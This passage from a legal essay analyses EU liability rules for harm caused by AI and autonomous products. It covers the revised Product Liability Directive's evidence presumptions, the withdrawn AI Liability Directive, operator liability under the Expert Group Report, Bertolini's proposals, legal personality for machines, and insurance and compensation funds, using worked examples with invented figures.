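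Finding 24 covers only rules "adopted by the lawmaker" and excludes "mere technical standards developing in practice" (p. 49). Harmonised standards fit neither description exactly, because the lawmaker does not adopt them but they are more official than industry habits. The experts also cite rules under the "New Regulatory Approach", which rely on harmonised standards for technical detail. The better reading excludes the standards themselves, because a firm can ignore one and still satisfy the law by other means. The text leaves some doubt, though, which one more sentence would have removed.

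### The evidence rules of the 2024 directive

The revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), still requires the claimant to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. It also adds a right to evidence and rebuttable presumptions.

A claimant whose case is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form if the cost and effort are proportionate. A defendant can seek evidence from the claimant too.

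The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose required evidence, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk in question, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

A broader presumption applies where the claimant, even after disclosure, faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect, the causal link or both, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. If the claimant shows that the element in question is likely, the court presumes it.

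The pedestrian would have a much easier case against the robot's manufacturer. If the robot swerved into her on a clear pavement, she could argue that it had obviously malfunctioned, without having to identify the faulty line of code. The manufacturer could try to prove that a hacker or a passer-by had caused the swerve.

These rules meet the objection about partial relief, because the court can presume the defect and the causal link together. They also bring Europe much closer to a common standard. The EU has legislated directly on evidence, as Bertolini and Episcopo said it could, and Member States may not adopt stricter or more lenient provisions unless the directive allows it. In its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, the German insurers' association GDV welcomed the German bill because it adds nothing to the directive's requirements.

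However, the new wording of the trigger is still vague. National courts will have to decide when difficulties are "excessive" and what makes a defect "likely", and they may disagree until the Court of Justice rules. The new wording may even be less generous to the owner of the bicycle. Finding 15 mentions disproportionate costs, whereas the directive mentions difficulties and gives complexity as the main example. A test can cost more than the bicycle without being complex. The directive introduces complexity with the words "in particular", which leaves room for courts to consider cost, but a claimant cannot rely on them to do so.

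The new rules also help people with small claims by abolishing the €500 deduction that Austrian law has so far applied to compensation for property damage, as Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*. With the deduction, the neighbour could recover only €400 for the bicycle, and suing with a 90% chance of success would be worth €210 instead of €660.

The European Parliament and Council did not adopt the logging proposal. The duty to disclose covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it applies to a producer that withholds its logs but does not clearly apply to one that kept none. The Expert Group had wanted to treat both in the same way. The provision on understandable evidence partly answers the objection about logs that victims cannot interpret, but the court decides how much help victims get.

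The directive clears up the doubt about standards, since only breach of a "mandatory" safety requirement triggers the presumption. It also defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires, which is close to what Bertolini and Episcopo proposed. The producer can still dispute causation. The claimant must demonstrate the breach, so their objection about the cost remains, although disclosure may now reduce it.

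### When the new rules begin

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, according to a correction published in May 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products. If the courier company's robot came onto the market in November 2026, the pedestrian cannot use the new presumptions, even if it hits her in 2030.

Member States have until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws. Januschewsky reports that the Bundestag adopted Germany's act on 8 October and that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria is late. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament in October, and the consultation ended on 12 November, but there was still no government bill on 4 December. Because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, claimants in Austria will have to rely on the existing Austrian act until the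 country legislates. The courts must interpret that act in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Claims based on fault

The Product Liability Directive does not help the pedestrian with a fault-based claim against the courier company. The European Commission proposed the *AI Liability Directive* on 28 September 2022 to help with such claims. It would have left national rules on fault in place and eased the burden of proof in what the European Parliament's summary calls a "very targeted and proportionate manner".

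The proposal relied on disclosure and two rebuttable presumptions. Under Article 3, as reproduced by EU Monitor, if a defendant ignored a court order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court would presume that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care. Under Article 4, subject to conditions, the court would presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output or its failure to produce one.

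According to the barrister McCormick (2022) in *New EU liability rules on AI*, one condition was that the claimant had proved the fault or the court had presumed it after non-disclosure. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.

Bertolini and Episcopo's objection to partial relief applies strongly to this design. Even if the courier company handed over all its records, the pedestrian would have to interpret them and prove that the company had breached a duty of care before Article 4 could help her. Article 4's presumption would cover the link between the company's fault and the robot's behaviour, but she would still have to prove that the robot's behaviour caused her injury. That is easy when a robot knocks someone down, but much harder when software gives a doctor bad advice and the patient might have deteriorated anyway. The proposal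 did better on divergence between national laws, because it would have given national courts common rules of evidence for AI claims, even though the underlying rules on fault would still have differed.

Stanciuc reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the economy more competitive. Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave the European Parliament a further reason on 22 October 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Síkela said that the Commission had supported the directive, but national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

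Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and asked the Commission to bring the law back. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued shortly before the debate that fines under that act punish companies without compensating victims. He also said the withdrawal left victims still struggling to prove fault and causation. Members on both the left and the right have raised concerns about liability. The German conservative Axel Voss included liability requirements in a proposal for international AI inspections. Risto Uuk, a policy researcher interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), listed Voss among the members concerned about gaps in the law.

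Benifei is right that the revised Product Liability Directive leaves a gap. It helps people who can blame a defective product, but someone harmed by the careless use of a product that isn't defective depends on national law. Reviving the 2022 text would give the pedestrian a right to the courier company's records, but she might still need an expert to identify the breach from them.

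## Deciding who pays and where the money comes from

Even if the law makes proof easier, a victim still has to work out whom to sue. The pedestrian with the broken leg would naturally think of the courier company, but the firm that supplies the robot's maps and updates may have more influence over how it moves. The Expert Group discussed at length whether strict liability should fall on the producer or on the owner, user or keeper. One argument for the producer was that faulty technology will cause most self-driving car accidents, and the producer can prevent those most cheaply. But the owner decides when and where to drive and benefits from the trip. If the producer were liable, owners would still pay for its insurance through the price of the car.

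The experts found these traditional categories unhelpful and instead chose the operator as the liable party, meaning whoever controls the technology and benefits from it. Control can mean anything from switching a machine on to determining what it does. The frontend operator decides on the use of the technology, as a private owner does with a car. The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and supports it, for instance by updating the car's maps and deciding when it needs maintenance. The backend operator also benefits, since it may profit from the data or charge by the hour. If there are two operators, the one with more control is strictly liable, since benefit is too hard to measure to be the test.

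The producer also remains liable for defects. A manufacturer that runs its cars' navigation service could therefore be liable both as producer, if the car is defective, and as operator, even if it is not.

### A crash that costs €100,000

In an example from Bertolini's 2020 study, a partly automated car runs over a pedestrian on a zebra crossing. The possible defendants are the owner, the driver, the manufacturer, the internet provider that connects the car to a "smart" road, the firm that runs the road's infrastructure, and any mobility service company that supplied the car.

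Suppose the pedestrian's loss is €100,000, the car is privately owned and drives itself, and a separate service firm is the backend operator. Under the Report, she must work out whether the owner or the service firm had more control. In a highly automated car, the service firm probably did, and it would have to pay her €100,000 without proof of fault or defect. If she sues the owner and the court decides that the service firm had more control, her strict liability claim fails, though national traffic law may still help her. She can also sue the manufacturer, but only for a defect.

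Suppose, again with invented figures, that an investigation finds the service firm 30% responsible, the manufacturer 50% and the company that made the sensors 20%. Under finding 31, each owes the victim the whole loss, but in recourse claims between them, each usually owes only its own share. Firms that form one commercial and technological unit instead owe their combined share jointly. Signs of such a unit include joint marketing, technical interdependence and parts made only for each other. If the sensor maker belongs to a unit and is bankrupt, the other firms in the unit have to cover its share.

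| Firm | Final cost if all can pay | Sensor maker bankrupt, no unit | Sensor maker bankrupt, unit with manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service firm (pays the victim first) | €30,000 | €50,000 | €30,000 |
| Manufacturer | €50,000 | €50,000 | €70,000 |
| Sensor maker | €20,000 | €0 | €0 |

With a single entry point, a statute would name the service firm in advance, so the pedestrian would know from the start whom to sue. The rules on recourse would be the same, and so would the resulting table. If the statute named the owner instead, the owner's insurer would pay the pedestrian and could try to recover the full €100,000 from the three firms.

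### Too many defendants

Bertolini and Episcopo object that the operator's liability is added to the producer's, so an accident has more potential defendants. The cost of sorting out who is responsible may deter small claims. A victim may also sue the weakest party, such as a car's owner, who may lack the money or the incentive to pursue the manufacturer afterwards. They also object that the Report does not explain how the two kinds of liability interact.

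This last criticism is mistaken. Under finding 6 of the Report, the two coexist, and where they overlap, the rules on multiple wrongdoers in finding 31 apply. Illustration 4 describes this case, in which the operator of an autonomous vehicle, or its insurer, pays the victim and passes some or all of the loss on to the producer. Bertolini accepted in 2020 that finding 31 could apply, and the 2021 article suggests joint liability that includes the producer as one possible solution.

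The criticism that victims must guess who is liable is stronger. Finding 11 makes liability depend on who had more control, which an injured pedestrian cannot see. But the experts recognised this problem on page 42, where they say that the legislator should ideally define which operator is liable under which circumstances. For highly automated cars, they suggest a provider that would enter each car in the national registry, take out insurance and recover the premiums through its fees. If several firms provided backend services, one would have to be designated for each car. This is effectively a single entry point, although the experts worked it out for only one class of applications.

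The danger of suing the weakest party depends on whether that party is insured. As Bertolini notes, EU law requires car owners to insure against liability and lets victims claim directly from the insurer. A pedestrian who sues the owner is in practice claiming from an insurance company, which can afford to seek recourse. The danger is greater with a robot mower, whose owner may be uninsured.

If the law named one party as liable, the pedestrian would still have her product liability claim against the manufacturer unless the legislator removed it. She would need that claim if the named party went bankrupt. The sensible version of a single entry point gives victims one certain defendant and leaves their other claims in place.

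Bertolini and Episcopo's conclusion is close to the Report's definition of the operator. They want strict liability for the party that benefits from the "use or commercialisation" of the technology and controls its risks, because that party is best placed to manage them. "Commercialisation" brings in producers. Managing a risk also includes paying for it, and the person in physical control may be badly placed to do that. For example, a surgeon guides a robot's arm, but the hospital can insure thousands of operations at once. The main difference is that Bertolini and Episcopo want the legislator to choose the liable party for each class of applications, whereas the Report treats this as the ideal and otherwise relies on a general test of control.

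### The risk-management approach

Bertolini's 2020 study turns this idea into a method for assigning liability. The party best able to identify a risk, reduce it and spread its cost would be strictly liable, even if it did nothing wrong.

This rests on the view that liability law should mainly compensate victims. Bertolini argues that a firm's reputation and product safety rules often prevent accidents more effectively than the threat of damages, and cites Helland and Tabarrok's 2012 research on general aviation. But aircraft makers work under close safety supervision, so the research is weak evidence about software that no authority checks before release. If liability does little to deter accidents, the law can choose a defendant for convenience and let prices, contracts and recourse claims distribute the loss.

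Bertolini takes EU consumer sales law as a model. Someone who buys a faulty kettle returns it to the shop, even though the shop did not make it, and the shop recovers its loss from its supplier. The comparison supports having one obvious defendant, but a shop usually owes only a repair, a replacement or a refund. Compensation for an injured pedestrian can far exceed the price of the machine, so the party named as liable needs insurance.

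The method's first step is to identify a class of applications with similar technology and legal problems. The second is to examine whether existing EU and national law gives victims an easy route to compensation. The legislator should intervene only if the law does not, by naming a strictly liable party, giving that party rights of recourse and, where appropriate, requiring insurance or capping its liability. Bertolini applied this method to four fields.

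| Field | Assessment of existing law | Who should pay first |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | Adequate | The employer, as now |
| Automated driving | Inadequate, because traffic and product liability overlap and national laws differ | The producer or the owner, under a new EU law |
| Medical robots and diagnostic tools | Inadequate for diagnostic tools, because doctors are too exposed | For diagnosis, the hospital or the tool's producer or provider; for autonomous surgical robots, most likely the producer |
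| Drones | Mostly adequate, though EU rules would help | The operator; for private flights the owner, alone or with the operator |

Industrial robots need no new law because an injured worker can claim from a social security scheme or the employer, even if a colleague was careless or nobody knows whether the robot was defective. The employer can then pursue the manufacturer or the firm that installed the robot. Both sides are professionals with access to technical expertise, so the employer mostly avoids the difficulties a consumer faces in a product liability claim.

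Deciding who pays is harder with diagnostic tools. If a producer states that its program is right 95% of the time and a doctor follows one of its errors, the patient may have no product liability claim, since an error within the disclosed rate probably isn't a defect. The doctor may face a claim for following the error, but may also face one for ignoring advice that turns out to be right. Bertolini fears that doctors will protect themselves by ordering unnecessary tests, and would therefore shield them from claims and make an institution pay.

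The method gives no definite answer for cars, although Bertolini considers reform more pressing there than for drones. The study says that the legislator must choose between producer and owner, but does not recommend either. Bertolini criticises the Report for failing to identify a single entry point, but the Report does at least propose a candidate. The choice between producer and owner may also influence which cars reach the market. In the 2025 study, Bertolini suggests that a producer liable for every accident might build cars without a steering wheel, while a rule that burdens the owner could favour a different design.

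### Bertolini's proposal of 2025

Bertolini's 2025 study for Parliament recommends strict liability for the systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. Bertolini still objects to risk tiers, arguing that the classification does not rest on measured risk and groups very different systems together, and that rules for separate classes would be clearer. But Bertolini now accepts the high-risk category for the sake of consistency, since the EU has already built its safety rules around it. Separate laws would also cost more and take longer.

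This acceptance comes with two conditions. An official procedure should certify in advance whether a system is high-risk, so that judges do not decide this after an accident. There should also be no second liability regime for all other AI, which could cover even a smart toothbrush. The second condition keeps part of the criticism of Parliament's 2020 draft, although Bertolini now uses that draft's strict liability rule as a model.

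The liable party would be a single operator or, preferably, the provider and the deployer as the AI Act defines them. A provider puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses one professionally. If the systems in the earlier examples count as high-risk, the liable party is easy to identify under these definitions. The courier company is the deployer of its robot. A private motorist is not a deployer, so the pedestrian on the crossing would claim from the provider. If a taxi company ran the car, she would claim from that company. It could still be unclear who the provider is if the car carried the manufacturer's name and its driving system carried another firm's. The defendant could escape liability only in cases of force majeure, an extraordinary outside event, and perhaps where the victim had behaved recklessly.

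Bertolini and Episcopo also explain why joint liability is not enough. In one example, a driver with a bionic hand leaves the road and dies. The driver may have steered badly, the hand may have misread a nerve signal, or a technician may have serviced it poorly. Joint liability binds only people who are already liable, and nobody knows whether the maintenance firm's work played any part. Finding 29 of the Report would not help the driver's family either, because it requires proof that at least one element of the commercial unit caused the harm.

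Lawmakers could make every operator liable regardless of the cause, but then each would insure against the whole loss and users would pay several premiums for one risk. Bertolini prefers a single defendant who can then seek reimbursement from others responsible, but leaves open joint liability between provider and deployer. The problem is smaller for the pedestrian on the crossing, because under strict liability for operating a car she only has to show that the car hit her.

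Bertolini ranked four options for the AI Liability Directive. The best was to turn it into a strict liability law. The second, an acceptable compromise, was to make defendants disprove fault for high-risk systems. Withdrawing the proposal was a bad option, but adopting it unchanged was worse, because a weak directive would make it harder to pass a better one. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, which by this ranking was better than adopting it unchanged.

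### Turning the machine into a company

A legislator could also give an autonomous system legal personality, so that the system itself could be held liable. The Expert Group considered this unnecessary for the purposes of liability (finding 8). Bertolini and Episcopo agree that machines are objects and have no moral claim to rights, but they think the Report rejects personality in too general terms. Companies are not human beings either, and the law treats them as persons because that is useful.

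Their model resembles a company. The machine would appear in a public register, disclose information, hold minimum capital and perhaps carry insurance. The firms that build and run it would own shares, receive its profits and bear its liabilities in proportion. Victims would sue the machine. Bertolini's example is an online system that gives advice and analyses data. Outside firms retrain it for individual clients, and it changes itself as it runs, so it may be impossible to say who caused a mistake.

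The Expert Group replies in Illustration 5 that if an autonomous car were itself liable, someone would have to pay its insurance premiums or give it assets. If the car had €200,000, a victim who lost €500,000 would be €300,000 short and would then try to sue whoever benefited from the car. If the car had enough money to pay in full, its legal personality would be a formality, because victims would receive what they receive under existing law.

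This reply is convincing for cars, which Bertolini agrees are poor candidates for legal personality. It does not fully answer the case of the advice system, where personality would help with coordination, because clients would have one defendant and the shareholders would have agreed in advance how to divide the loss. But Bertolini concedes that setting up an ordinary company to run the system could produce equivalent results, though a special legal form might have different rules on tax, capital and disclosure. The 2020 study also accepts that other legal tools are preferable to personality for most, if not all, existing applications.

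The experts wrote that there is "currently" no need for legal personality, so their disagreement with Bertolini and Episcopo is mostly about the future. The experts also gave their reasons, so the charge that they rejected legal personality without argument is unfair.

### When nobody will insure the risk

Every version of strict liability depends on a defendant who can pay. Under finding 33 of the Report, compulsory insurance is more suitable the more frequent or severe the possible harm is, and the less able the operator is to compensate victims alone. Bertolini and Episcopo mostly agree, but point out that insurers may not offer cover if a risk is too large, too hard to calculate or shared by too few users.

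Some invented figures illustrate the last problem. Suppose each user of a bionic hand has a 1% chance per year of an accident costing €500,000, so the average yearly cost is €5,000 per user. With 100 users, premiums of €5,000 raise €500,000, enough for one accident, but there is about a 26% chance of two or more in a year. With 100,000 users, yearly claims would usually stay within about 6% of the average. The insurer of the small group must therefore charge much more than €5,000 per user or refuse cover.

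A duty to insure can stop people from using a technology if no insurer will cover them. EU law already requires insurance for many drones, but Bertolini observes that insurers have no duty to accept drone operators as customers.

Bertolini and Episcopo would make more use of no-fault compensation funds, which pay victims without a finding that anyone was to blame. Producers, service providers or users could finance a fund through fees, or the state could do so through taxes. They think public money is especially justified where a fundamental right is at stake, as with devices for people with disabilities. Alternatively, users could buy insurance against their own injuries.

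A fund can be combined with a cap on liability. With a cap, insurers know the most they could have to pay, which makes a policy easier to price, but victims bear any loss above it. Parliament's 2020 draft set a limit of €2 million for death and injury from a single operation of a high-risk system. If five people each suffered injury losses of €800,000 in one crash, they would receive €400,000 each. In 2020 Bertolini supported caps designed for particular technologies. In the 2025 study he opposes a single limit because no figure suits both a household device and a crash with many victims. By accepting the AI Act's broad category, he has given up caps, which could make large risks easier to insure.

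Bertolini and Episcopo read the Report too narrowly when they say it suggests funds only for harm caused by unidentified or uninsured wrongdoers. Finding 34 covers anyone who is entitled to compensation but cannot obtain it, which would include the victim of a known defendant that has gone bankrupt. The Expert Group also discusses uninsurable risks and a scheme for victims of cybercrime (pp. 61–63).

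Bertolini and Episcopo are right, though, that the Report gives funds a smaller role. Under finding 34, a victim must have a valid claim under the ordinary liability rules before a fund compensates her. They want funds that replace much of this litigation, which would help the owner of the €900 bicycle more than any rule on evidence. But a producer paying a flat fee gains nothing from making its product safer. A fund could restore some of that incentive by charging more for products involved in more accidents, which requires counting accidents but not litigating their causes.
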